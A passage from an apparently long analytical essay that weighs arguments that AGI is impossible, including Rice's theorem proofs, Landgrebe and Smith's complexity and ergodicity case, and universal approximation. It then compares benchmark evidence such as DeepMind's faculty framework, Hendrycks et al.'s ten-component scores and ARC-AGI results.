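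The proof uses Rice's theorem, which is about properties of what programs do. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has the property. A program that could do this could also tell whether any given program ever finishes, which Turing proved impossible. For example, to find out whether a program X finishes, we could build an agent that runs X first and behaves like an AGI only after X has finished. This agent would be an AGI if and only if X finishes, so a program that could always recognize AGI could always tell whether programs finish.

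This proof can't show that AGI is impossible, because it assumes that at least one agent is an AGI. If there were none, a program could correctly answer "no" for every agent. The result also wouldn't stop anyone from recognizing particular AGIs. No program can determine, for every program, whether it finishes, but any programmer can see that a program that only prints "hello" does. People don't have an infallible method for deciding which agents have general intelligence either.

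Applying Rice's theorem here is also a problem, because the theorem is about programs with no time limit and the paper's definition limits how long an agent may run. An agent limited to a million steps can't wait indefinitely for X to finish, and anyone can find out whether X finishes within a million steps by running it. If the number of tasks is finite, an examiner could in principle test the agent on all of them. A similar result might still hold for agents whose limits grow with the size of the task, but it would need a separate proof.

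The paper concludes that because an agent can't certify itself as an AGI, self-improvement schemes that depend on such certification are "ill-posed". This affects only schemes that need a perfect certificate. A system could still improve itself by keeping changes that raise its test scores, as the paper accepts.

Two of the paper's other theorems concern how fragile general intelligence is, and one of them is about distribution shift. Suppose the definition of AGI lets an agent fail on 5% of tasks, and the agent can't do a certain task that currently never comes up. If that task becomes 6% of the total, the agent no longer counts as an AGI. The proof only covers shifts larger than the permitted failure rate, 5% in this example, although the paper says that "arbitrarily small" shifts can have this effect. People are just as fragile by this standard, since someone who doesn't know Finnish would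 stop qualifying if 6% of all tasks were Finnish crosswords.

The other theorem, about robustness, is wrong as stated. The definition allows a certain share of tasks to go worse when conditions change, but according to the proof, any harm breaks the guarantee. If the allowed share is 5% and 1% of tasks go worse, the guarantee still holds. The mistake is in the last line of the proof, which requires 1 to be no greater than 1 minus the allowed share. That is false unless the allowed share is zero.

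*The Infinite Choice Barrier*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes further and claims that AGI is "formally impossible". Its theorem is that if no program can list the set of problems, any program that always gives an answer will make an arbitrarily large error on at least one of them. The post also relies on the fact that no program can decide in general whether another program's answers are nearly optimal, but this doesn't show that every program's answers are bad.

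A simple example shows that the theorem is false without further assumptions. No program can list all the programs that run forever. But if the problems are these programs, and the task is to say whether each one contains an even number of characters, a program that counts characters gets every answer right. Even if the theorem were true, it would not separate machines from people, because people also make mistakes on at least one problem.

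## Whether a brain, or what it does, can be modelled at all

Each side's most general argument is about the brain. Optimists argue that a computer can do whatever a brain does, because a brain is a physical object and computers can simulate physical objects. Landgrebe and Smith argue that brains belong to a class of systems that nobody can model well enough to reproduce what they do. If either argument worked, it would cover every component ability, and there would be no need to examine judgement, insight or creativity separately.

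### Simulating the physics

The optimist's argument runs:

1. A brain is a physical system of finite size.
2. A universal computer can simulate any finite physical system.
3. So a universal computer can simulate a brain.
4. A simulated brain with suitable inputs and outputs would perform as well as the original.
5. So a machine can have every component ability that a person has.

Step 1 rests on observation. Injuries, drugs and electrical stimulation of the brain all change how people think, and nobody has found a mental ability that survives without a brain. Landgrebe and Smith accept this step and describe their own position as a strict form of materialism.

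Step 2 is the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, which the physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing had held that a Turing machine can calculate whatever a person can calculate by mechanically following a procedure. Deutsch extended this claim to every physical process. His principle is a conjecture. The tested laws of physics seem to allow simulation, but nobody knows all the laws, and the process that Penrose looks for in the brain would be a counterexample if it exists. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023), a reader's review of Landgrebe and Smith's book, makes the principle conditional, stating that quantum computers can emulate every process that physics permits if quantum mechanics is enough to describe reality. The reviewer leaves open whether a Turing machine can have general intelligence.

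Even if the principle is true, a simulation may be impractical. Deutsch showed that an ordinary computer can't satisfy the principle exactly for quantum systems, so he described a quantum computer that could. An ordinary computer can approximate a quantum system, but the number of quantities it has to track doubles with every added particle that has two possible states. For 300 such particles, that number is 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

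A large quantum computer would avoid this problem, but it would still have to start from the right state. In quantum mechanics, the state ψ of an isolated system at time t is

ψ(t) = e^(−iHt/ħ) ψ(0)

where ψ(0) is the starting state, H describes the energies and interactions of the parts, and ħ is a constant of nature. Landgrebe and Smith's objection that nobody could obtain H and ψ(0) for a brain seems to be right. Quantum mechanics even rules out discovering the complete state of a single system by measuring it.

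But step 4 doesn't require an exact copy. The molecules in a brain jostle constantly, and a cup of coffee affects huge numbers of them, yet people can still add. Whatever gives them this ability must survive large changes in the brain's exact physical state. So a model that leaves out most of the physical detail might have the ability too.

Nobody knows how much detail a model could leave out. Astral Codex Ten mentions that in 2023 researchers still could not model the behaviour of a roundworm with only 302 neurons, although they had mapped all the connections. Work on fruit flies has been more encouraging. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues used a wiring diagram to build a simplified simulation of more than 125,000 neurons in a fly's brain, and it correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in tasting and feeding. The simulation is still far from a working copy of a fly, and a human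 brain has about 86 billion neurons.

Landgrebe and Smith also object that even an exact simulation of one brain would not predict an open environment, because it would follow only one of the many courses events could take. But a brain doesn't predict its whole environment either. If the simulation received the same kinds of input as a person and responded as a person would, it would perform as well as a person, which is all step 4 means.

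### Approximating the function

Engineers could also ignore the brain's physics and try to copy only the relation between what goes in and what comes out. Optimists often support this idea with the universal approximation theorem, versions of which George Cybenko and, separately, Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White published in 1989. It is about networks with a single middle layer, which calculate

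g(x) = C·σ(Ax + b)

Here x is a list of input numbers, A, b and C contain the adjustable connection strengths and thresholds, and σ is a simple function that each unit in the middle layer applies to its input to produce its output. In its general form, the theorem is that if σ is not a polynomial, networks of this kind can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded range of inputs to within any margin of error, however small, over the whole range.

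For example, suppose a network has to square numbers between 0 and 1, and σ leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Each unit can then add one bend to a line. With ten units, the network can produce ten straight pieces that meet the true curve at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. Its largest error is 0.0025, halfway between neighbouring points. With 100 units, the largest error falls to 0.000025.

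The theorem guarantees nothing outside the range. There, the ten-unit network continues its last straight piece, so for an input of 10 it gives about 18 instead of 100.

Unlike the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, universal approximation is a proven theorem. Landgrebe and Smith accept it but point out three limits:

- It shows that a suitable network exists, not that training on a finite amount of data will find it.
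- It covers a bounded range of inputs, whereas the situations that people face are open-ended.
- It assumes a fixed function to approximate, and a complex system may not have one.

The first limit is the most serious. The method in the example also becomes unworkable as the number of inputs grows, because a grid with 10 points along each of 100 inputs has 10¹⁰⁰ points.

The other two limits are weaker. A life lasts a limited time and the senses take in a limited amount, so the range of inputs is bounded, although enormous. A person may answer the same question differently on different days, but the function can still be fixed if its input includes everything that has happened to the person so far. If chance is involved, the function can give probabilities. But nobody lives through the same history twice, so a learner has to generalize from histories that are only similar, which brings back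 the first limit.

Landgrebe and Smith agree that the theorem shows that "representational capacity is not the bottleneck". The philosopher Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, complains that they sometimes treat the theorem as a limitation, as if it meant that neural networks can only fit curves. He considers the ability to approximate any continuous function a remarkable achievement. The theorem does rule out one possible barrier, because for every continuous relation between bounded inputs and outputs, some network can approximate it. It doesn't show that a network can learn the relation.

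### What evolution shows

Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. This observation supports the conclusions that the laws of physics permit general intelligence and that a process can produce it without understanding it. The second conclusion counts against the assumption, which McCarthy and his colleagues shared with Landgrebe and Smith, that somebody has to describe intelligence before anyone can build it.

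But evolution produced brains made of living cells. To conclude that a computer could be as intelligent, we also need the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle or some other reason to think that intelligence doesn't depend on the material.

The existence of human brains also doesn't show that intelligence is easy to produce. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years and vast numbers of animals to produce them. And as Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom discussed in 2012, only intelligent beings can ask how intelligence arose, so they will always find that it evolved on their own planet, even if this happens on only one planet in a trillion.

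Replying to critics of their book, Landgrebe and Smith said that nobody could engineer an evolutionary process that leads to intelligence, because nobody has a mathematical model of how evolution works. But engineers already use variation and selection without being able to predict the result. In 2006, NASA launched small satellites with an antenna designed by an evolutionary computer program. Designing an antenna is far easier than producing intelligence, but the example shows that people can search for a design without first having a theory of what it should look like.

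### Landgrebe and Smith's argument

The most developed case against automation comes from Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, a book that first appeared in 2022 and had a second edition in 2025. Slightly shortened, their argument is:

1. Building AGI requires technology with an intelligence at least comparable to that of people.
2. The only way to engineer this is to emulate the human neurocognitive system (roughly, the brain and nervous system) in software.
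3. To emulate a system, we need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The human neurocognitive system is complex.
6. So AGI is impossible.

They use "complex" in a more specific sense than "complicated", and Simon lists the seven features they look for. A complex system changes its own boundaries and parts over time, its parts interact differently depending on their kind, and several physical forces act in it at once. It draws energy from outside, and its behaviour depends on its surroundings. It is also chaotic, meaning that tiny differences at the start can become large ones later, and non-ergodic.

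They contrast complex systems with what they call logic systems, whose behaviour people can predict from equations and rules. In their view every machine is a logic system, at least while it works properly. They say a nuclear reactor is a logic system until it gets out of control.

In a symposium on the book, William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at Smith's university, notes that Landgrebe and Smith define complex systems almost as systems that nobody can predictively model (*Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, 2024). If so, step 4 is true more or less by definition, but step 5 becomes much harder to establish. Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that nobody can model the aspects of the brain that matter for intelligence, not just that the brain is chaotic or exchanges energy with its surroundings.

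### Ergodicity and a losing bet

In their 2026 essay, Landgrebe and Smith say that the formal core of their argument is that complex systems are not ergodic. A process is ergodic if the average over one very long run equals the average across all possible runs. For a quantity X that changes with time, this means

lim(T→∞) (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt = E[X]

The left side is the average over a single run as its length T grows without limit, and E[X] is the average across all runs. Dice rolls are ergodic because one person who rolls a die a million times gets about the same average as a million people who each roll once.

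A box holds equal numbers of two kinds of bent coin. One kind lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. Each person picks a coin at random and keeps it. Across many people, about half of all tosses are heads, but each person's own tosses settle near 90% or 10% heads. This process is non-ergodic, yet after a dozen tosses anyone can predict their own coin quite well.

Landgrebe and Smith use a different example, from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a fair coin toss multiplies a gambler's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6. The average factor is (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05, an average gain of 5% a round. But a typical gambler wins about as often as she loses, and one win and one loss multiply her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. Her typical factor per round is therefore √0.9, or about 0.949, a loss of about 5%.

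After 100 rounds, average wealth has grown to 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 131 times the starting amount. A gambler with 50 wins and 50 losses has 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005 times what she started with, so £1,000 would have shrunk to about £5. A few very lucky people keep the average up. Only about 14% of gamblers finish with more than they started with, and about 1% finish above the average.

This process is non-ergodic, but a gambler who understands it can still make money. Suppose she stakes only a quarter of her wealth in each round. A win then multiplies her total wealth by 1.125 and a loss by 0.9. A win and a loss together multiply it by 1.0125, so her wealth typically grows by a factor of √1.0125, or about 1.006, per round.

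| Share of wealth staked | Average factor per round | Typical factor per round | Average after 100 rounds | Typical result after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.05 | 0.949 | 131 | 0.005 |
| A quarter | 1.0125 | 1.006 | 3.5 | 1.9 |

Staking a quarter gives the highest typical growth, according to a formula that John Kelly published in 1956. So people have modelled this non-ergodic process mathematically and found the best way to act in it, and a computer can apply the result.

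Landgrebe and Smith don't claim otherwise. They write that "the simple example does not generalise to real complex systems", because those systems lack regularity (recurrent patterns). But then the lack of patterns would make modelling impossible, not non-ergodicity. The claim that these systems lack patterns needs its own argument, and it is hard to believe of human life as a whole. Language, traffic and table manners are full of recurrent patterns, and Landgrebe and Smith accept that language models capture mostly correct syntax.

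### From non-ergodicity to distribution shift

Landgrebe and Smith connect ergodicity to machine learning through the way that learning systems measure error. During training, a system f sees n examples, each consisting of an input xᵢ and a correct answer yᵢ, and adjusts itself to reduce its average error:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where ℓ measures how wrong each answer is. This average is a good guide to future errors if the future examples come from the same distribution as the training examples. Landgrebe and Smith argue that there will always be a distribution shift, because human intelligence and its environment are non-ergodic.

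The conclusion may well be true, but it doesn't follow from non-ergodicity. In the coin bet, wealth is non-ergodic, yet the chances of winning and losing don't change from round to round. Distribution shift can also occur in an ergodic process. If wet and dry decades alternate at random in a region, its average rainfall over many centuries equals the average across all possible histories, so its rainfall is ergodic. But a system trained during a dry decade will face a distribution shift when a wet one begins.

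Whether there is a shift can also depend on what a system measures. A program trained to predict the gambler's wealth in pounds would soon encounter amounts that were not in its training data, while one trained on the ratio of each round's wealth to the previous round's would encounter only 1.5 and 0.6, however long the game continued. Much of the work in science and machine learning is finding descriptions that stay the same while other things change.

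Landgrebe and Smith argue that no training set could be adequate for some activities, and conversation is their main example. In their reply to critics, they point out that after a few exchanges, a conversation could have taken more courses than there are stars in the galaxy. But a learner doesn't need to see every case. There are about 10²⁰⁰ pairs of 100-digit numbers, and children learn to add any of them from a few hundred examples. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that addition follows a strict rule and conversation doesn't. The disagreement would then be about how much structure conversation has, and counting the possible conversations can't settle that.

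They also predict that machines will be unable to handle token sequences absent from their training data. Taken literally, this is already false, because people constantly write sentences that are not in any model's training data, and language models respond sensibly to many of them. The prediction is more plausible if it refers to unfamiliar kinds of situation, but then someone has to say how unfamiliar they must be and whether people could handle them.

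The second edition of the book adds an argument about practical intelligence, which operates below the level of consciousness. Landgrebe and Smith say machines can't acquire it because nobody could ever provide the training data. Skilled people often can't describe what they do, but cameras and sensors can record their movements, and some systems generate their own data by practising. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play the board game Go better than any person by playing against itself, without studying any human games.

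### Whether a machine needs a model of the brain

Near the end of their essay, Landgrebe and Smith write that it is impossible to model complex non-ergodic processes mathematically, but that the human brain can respond to them adequately "without any preparation". They call this ability intelligence. (A brain does have preparation, from evolution and from years of learning.)

This is a problem for their argument. Either brains respond well without an adequate model of their environment, in which case responding well doesn't require one, or they have such a model, in which case one is possible. Either way, the difficulty of modelling the environment can't by itself prevent a machine from performing as well as a person.

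Their argument therefore depends on step 2, the claim that the only way to get human-level intelligence is to emulate the system that produces it in people. Rapaport objects that AGI needs only simulation, not emulation. One agent simulates another's behaviour if it produces the same results by any method. It emulates the behaviour if it also produces them in the same way, perhaps even with the same algorithm. For example, a pocket calculator simulates a child's multiplication but doesn't emulate it, because it works in binary and has no memorized tables. Rapaport adds that there is no generic brain, so a machine only has to fall within the range of human intelligence.

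Landgrebe and Smith themselves define AGI partly by performance. By their definition, a machine would count as AGI if it could cope with the problems that arise in people's surroundings about as adequately as people do. This part of the definition doesn't require the machine to work like a brain.

Simon reaches a similar conclusion by asking what it means to cope. He reconstructs an argument he finds in an earlier article by Landgrebe and Smith. It holds that people cope with complex systems, that a computer could cope with them only by modelling them adequately, and that nobody can model them adequately, so brains are not computers. If coping means doing as well as someone with an adequate model would, people don't cope. Nobody can tell whether it will rain on a particular street a month from now, so travellers pack suntan lotion and an umbrella. If coping means getting by in this way, an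 adequate model isn't necessary, and a computer can use rules of thumb too.

In their reply, Landgrebe and Smith agreed that this argument is flawed but denied making it. They also said that a machine doesn't become a complex system just by producing similar output. That is true, but it doesn't support step 2, because a machine whose output is good enough has automated the ability, whatever kind of system it is.

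They gave the same answer to the suggestion that someone might invent an entirely new kind of device. It would still be a logic system, they said, so it couldn't run the processes of a complex system. This rules out AGI only if the tasks can't be performed any other way, which is the point in dispute. They accepted that the original AlphaGo, a 2016 program that did study human games, was more capable at Go than people, but denied that it was more intelligent, because it couldn't solve problems it hadn't met before. Yet after the opening, nearly every position in a game of Go is new to both players. AlphaGo therefore shows that a logic system can deal with some kinds of novelty, though not that a machine can have general intelligence, since it can only play Go.

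### How accurate a model would have to be

The question of accuracy remains even if engineers do try to model the brain. Rapaport quotes a passage from the book in which Landgrebe and Smith say that any approximation of a complex system will fail because its results "will deviate exponentially from reality". For chaotic systems this is a real limit on prediction, and a simple formula shows how it works:

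xₙ₊₁ = 4xₙ(1 − xₙ)

When the formula is applied repeatedly to two starting numbers between 0 and 1 that differ by one part in ten million, the gap between the results roughly doubles at each step. After about two dozen steps the two sequences are unrelated, but in the long run each is still above 0.5 about half the time. A model with a slightly wrong starting number therefore can't predict the fiftieth value, though it can predict very well what kind of sequence the formula will produce.

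Simon applies the same point to brains. Forecasters can't predict which houses a particular hurricane will hit next week, but they can simulate a typical hurricane. Similarly, a model might fail to predict which of two good jobs a particular person will choose, yet still make choices as sensible as hers. Landgrebe and Smith's argument may show that nobody can build an exact duplicate of an individual, but AGI requires only a machine with the same kind of ability.

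Simon adds that the same problem affects artificial neural networks. Without knowing a network's exact connection strengths, nobody can reliably duplicate all its decisions, because a small difference in one connection can change a close decision and everything that follows. Yet a neural network is a computer program. So the difficulty of duplicating an individual brain doesn't show that the brain does anything a computer can't.

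Rapaport also argues that Landgrebe and Smith expect too much of machines. Discussing self-driving cars, they write that people need the sort of reliability that a mathematical proof can provide. Human drivers don't offer this. Rapaport thinks it matters whether the cars reduce the total number of serious accidents, even if they cause some accidents that people would have avoided. Landgrebe and Smith also take it as a sign of an inadequate model of language when a machine fails to understand a pun or gives a routine answer to an urgent cry for help, but Rapaport points out that people sometimes do these things too.

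They replied that perfection plays no part in their argument, although Rapaport uses the word or its variants 33 times. They claimed that nobody knows how to emulate intelligence at any level of exactness. For example, they said, nobody can explain how a foraging parrot masters a new situation without trial and error, let alone how people produce intelligent speech. Rapaport had also asked what turbulence has to do with thinking, and they answered that the blood flow that keeps neurons working is turbulent.

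This reply makes their position more reasonable, but it also weakens the conclusion. If no model has to be perfect, a proof that perfect models are impossible isn't enough, and they need to show that every imperfect model will fall short of human performance. The fact that nobody can explain the parrot today doesn't show that it can't be explained. The turbulence in a person's blood vessels may also be irrelevant to the tasks, just as the exact flow of air through a laptop's fan has no effect on the laptop's arithmetic.

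### Whether new mathematics could help

Landgrebe and Smith compare the impossibility of AGI to that of a perpetual motion machine. They also say they mean mathematical impossibility, and give the example of Turing's proof that no program can tell in every case whether another program will finish. Rapaport thinks neither comparison holds. A perpetual motion machine would violate well-established laws of physics, whereas no known law forbids AGI. Turing derived a contradiction from the assumption that such a program exists, and Landgrebe and Smith have no comparable derivation.

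Rapaport therefore separates the claim that people currently know no mathematical methods for modelling complex systems in the way required from the claim that there can be no such methods. He says that Landgrebe and Smith assert the second but give evidence only for the first, mostly a detailed survey of existing methods and AI projects. A survey can't rule out a method nobody has thought of, and Rapaport found this one incomplete even for existing methods. In one passage, Landgrebe and Smith name three types of logic that a computer can handle, and Rapaport lists three more, including one that colleagues at their own university had worked on for some 40 years.

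Landgrebe and Smith try to exclude future methods by arguing that the necessary discoveries would have to be more far-reaching than Newton and Leibniz's invention of calculus. They also say that Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg concluded that such an advance will never come. The physicists' judgement deserves some weight, but Rapaport observes that people before Newton could not have imagined calculus either. Landgrebe and Smith replied that the restriction probably lies in human biology, since mathematics can describe only regularities and people have no other tool. But mathematicians have made irregular things more tractable before, for instance by inventing probability theory, which describes regularities in the results of many random events.

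New mathematics may not be necessary anyway. Landgrebe and Smith seem to allow that the brain's behaviour might be computable once known. If so, a program that reproduces it could exist, even though nobody can write it down. Elsewhere in the essay they say that processes people can't model are not computable, but this is consistent only if by "computable" they mean something like "computable with the models people can get".

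They then have to show that no search will ever find such a program, or a different program that performs as well. They say that optimization algorithms such as those behind language models can't produce an adequate model either. Their reasons are the lack of a stable training distribution and their view of what the human mind can create. They also cite audits of AI benchmarks, but they agree that flawed tests don't show that AGI is impossible. None of this establishes that a search must fail, though it does show that a successful search would have to find a system that keeps working when its circumstances change, at least as well as people do.

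## How to test a claimed barrier against what machines have done

A barrier claim implies that no machine will ever match people on certain tasks, so one machine that does refutes it. Machines' failures can't establish the claim, since they show only that nobody has automated the ability yet.

The test works best if, before anyone sees a score, both sides agree on the tasks, the human baseline (how well people do them) and what result would refute the claim. Suppose a sceptic claims that no machine can cope with new situations. The tasks could be 50 unpublished computer games that come without instructions. Two hundred adults play them, and each machine gets the same information and number of moves. The claim fails if some machine beats the median adult across these games and again across 50 new ones. A sceptic who thinks games are too simple should say so and name harder tasks before the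 test, because the objection would be less convincing after a machine has won.

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) follow much the same plan in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind. They list ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions such as planning, problem solving, and social cognition. They propose testing each one with a variety of tasks that developers have never seen, and having an independent party check both the tasks and the results. They would compare each system with a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education and work under the same conditions. Its score on each faculty is the percentage of these people it outperforms.

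One of their possible profiles is a system above the human median on all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would meet this standard. If scores follow a bell curve and every pair of faculties has a correlation of 0.5, about the average for human ability tests, one in eleven would. To test a claimed barrier for a single ability, a system only needs to reach the median on that ability.

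Burnell and colleagues illustrate the framework with hypothetical systems instead of scoring real ones, and say that existing tests leave large gaps. Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced the framework in *Measuring progress toward AGI* and offered $200,000 in prizes for better tests of the five faculties with the largest gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. So in March 2026, DeepMind's researchers thought that half the faculties on their list lacked good tests.

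### A score with ten components

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) scored real systems in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a ...". They divide these abilities into ten components based on CHC theory, the leading psychometric theory, each worth up to 10 points, so a system with 100 points would be an AGI.

| Component | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
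|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total rose from 27 to 57 while long-term memory storage stayed at 0. Tests of this component include recalling someone's name the next day, summarizing the ending of a story from yesterday, and applying a new accounting format learned earlier in the week. The rise in the total therefore doesn't refute a sceptic who claims that nobody can automate this ability.

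But the table also shows that a score of 0 is weak evidence of a barrier. GPT-4 scored 0 on four abilities, and within two and a half years three of those scores had become 7, 4 and 6. One of the three was for on-the-spot reasoning, so anyone who had treated that zero as a barrier would soon have been wrong.

The total has other limits, many of which Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. Equal weights are only one reasonable choice. People grade the systems by hand against a description of each task, so two graders may disagree. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out physical skills. A full score also requires mastery of everything on the list, which most graduates could not achieve. Burnell and colleagues criticize existing efforts of this kind for lacking solid comparisons with people. Without such a comparison, a score of 57 points can't mean that GPT-5 was 57% as intelligent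 as a person. In August 2026, the website maintained by Hendrycks and colleagues still showed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so newer models have no official score.

### What a zero does to an average

Adding up points lets a strength make up for a weakness. A system with 90% on one component and 10% on another has the same average as a system with 50% on both. But the geometric mean, which for two scores is the square root of their product, is √(90 × 10) = 30 for the uneven system and 50 for the balanced one.

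For ten scores it is the tenth root of their product. With GPT-5's points as percentages, this gives

(90 × 100 × 100 × 70 × 40 × 0 × 40 × 40 × 60 × 30)^(1/10) = 0

GPT-4's geometric mean is also 0. By this measure, two and a half years of progress had no effect.

Fourati proposes a compromise, which he calls a coherence-based measure. It uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent p:

AGIₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

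Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores on the n components. When p is 1, AGIₚ is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, and when p is −1, it is the harmonic mean, which weak scores lower even more. Fourati's final score is the average of AGIₚ over all values of p from −1 to 1.

| System | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0 | p = −1 | Average over p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
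| GPT-5 | 58 | 50 | 16 | 0 | 24 |

Fourati starts from a total of 58 for GPT-5, one point more than the published figure. A single zero score makes a geometric mean 0, so he replaces zeros with a tiny positive number and gets 16 for GPT-5. The result depends heavily on that number. With the published scores, replacing the zero with 0.0001% gives a geometric mean of about 15, 0.01% gives 24, and 1% gives 39. No memory test is precise enough to justify using one of these replacements over another.

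The strict averages can also exaggerate progress. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% on memory storage and is otherwise the same. The ordinary average would rise from 57 to 60, while the geometric mean would rise from 0 to 54.

He argues that his measure is more realistic because GPT-5's score of 24 is close to the 10% to 18% that versions of GPT-5 scored on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. This is weak support, because percentages on different tests have no common scale and GPT-5.2 did far better on those puzzles a few months later.

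Choosing between the averages means answering an earlier question about barrier claims, whether general intelligence requires the component at all. The geometric mean gives 0 to anyone who scores 0 on a single component, so using it assumes that every component is indispensable. That can't be right for hearing, since a person born deaf may have no auditory processing and still be highly intelligent. The assumption is more plausible for other components, but it needs an argument beyond the choice of formula. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend publishing the score for each component along with the total, and someone testing a barrier claim needs those component scores too.

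### Memory and continual learning

Long-term memory storage is the best candidate in the table for a barrier, so we should ask whether general intelligence requires it. In 1953 surgeons removed parts of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy, and he could no longer form lasting memories of new facts and events. He still scored above average on an IQ test two years later, but he couldn't live independently or learn a new profession. General intelligence, as we use the term here, includes the tasks that people can learn to do. Many of those tasks take weeks or years to learn, so general intelligence requires long-term memory storage.

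Language models lack this ability because their connection strengths usually stay fixed after training. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, describe this as a kind of amnesia, since the model starts afresh each session. Engineers work around it by giving the model a very long text, or by storing documents outside the model and retrieving relevant passages. In *A Definition of AGI*, which Khoja also worked on, Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" because they use a strong component to cover for a weak one. The blogger chrhenning, in *Continual Learning*, points out that information is lost once the text grows too long, and gives the example of a household robot that can't remember which plants it watered last week.

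Workarounds should count, since only performance on the tasks matters here and people use notebooks too. Burnell and colleagues also favour testing the whole system, including its built-in tools. By the time GPT-5 came out, ChatGPT could already refer to a user's earlier conversations, so the whole product might pass a test of recalling yesterday's shopping list. A more serious objection is that these workarounds perform badly. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, long contexts are expensive to run and fail when a task needs days or weeks of accumulated experience. A fair test would be to have a system and several new employees do the same office job for three months, then compare how much each had improved.

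Until some machine passes a test like that, this component is still unautomated, but nobody in this debate has given a reason why it must remain so. Khoja and Hiscott think continual learning needs a breakthrough about as large as the one that produced the first reasoning models in 2024. They expect ordinary engineering to close all the other gaps in the table. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest one possible design, a module that keeps adjusting the model's connection strengths as it gains experience.

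### One supposed barrier: solving new puzzles

The ability to solve unfamiliar problems has been tested for longer. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet argued that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills, so tests should use problems that nobody can prepare for. He created a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, in which a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. After OpenAI's o3 did well on these puzzles, ARC Prize, the organization that runs the tests, released a harder set called ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025.

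ARC-AGI-3, which came a year later, replaces the grids with small video games. Players must explore each game, work out its goal, and plan many moves ahead. ARC Prize keeps some games hidden so that nobody can memorize them, and it rewards efficient exploration.

| Test | System | Setup | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-5 Pro, 2025 | General-purpose model | About 18% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Best entry in the 2025 competition | Specialized system, private puzzles, $0.20 per puzzle | 24% |
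| ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | General-purpose model, another hidden set | Above 50% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 4.6, spring 2026 | Semi-private games | 0.50% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-5.5, 2026 | Semi-private games | 0.43% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Semi-private games | 30.16% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Semi-private games, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Semi-private games, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

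According to ARC Prize, the competition entry that reached 24% was the best of 15,154 entries from 1,455 teams. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports the scores of GPT-5.5 and of Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 0.18%. The ARC Prize Foundation published the later results in *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026).

A harness is the software around a model that passes information to it and carries out its moves. GPT-6 Astra's two scores are from the same day, so the difference between them isn't due to progress over time. The Standard harness is the same for every company's model, and ARC Prize treats the score from it, 62.7%, as the figure to compare with other systems. The Provider Adapter harness, which produced the 99.9%, adds features that OpenAI designed to manage the model's context, the text it can draw on at any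 moment. Since the question is what machines can do, it is fair to count a good harness as part of the machine. But if those features help only with games like these, the 99.9% is weaker evidence than it seems of how well the system handles new situations in general.

ARC Prize reports that people can solve all the games. We can't tell from this how a typical player would score, so it is hard to say exactly when a machine has matched one. Even so, the barrier has largely fallen in the form that ARC-AGI-3 tests. A sceptic who cited scores below 1% in spring 2026 as evidence that machines can't handle novelty would have had to withdraw that evidence by September. The result doesn't settle whether machines can cope with the open-ended novelty that Landgrebe and Smith have in mind, since even an unfamiliar game is much simpler than an unfamiliar city. ARC Prize itself said it wasn't claiming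 that GPT-6 Astra is an AGI.

### What happened to earlier lists of barriers

Several people have published lists of abilities that machines lack, and checking a whole list is more informative than following one item.

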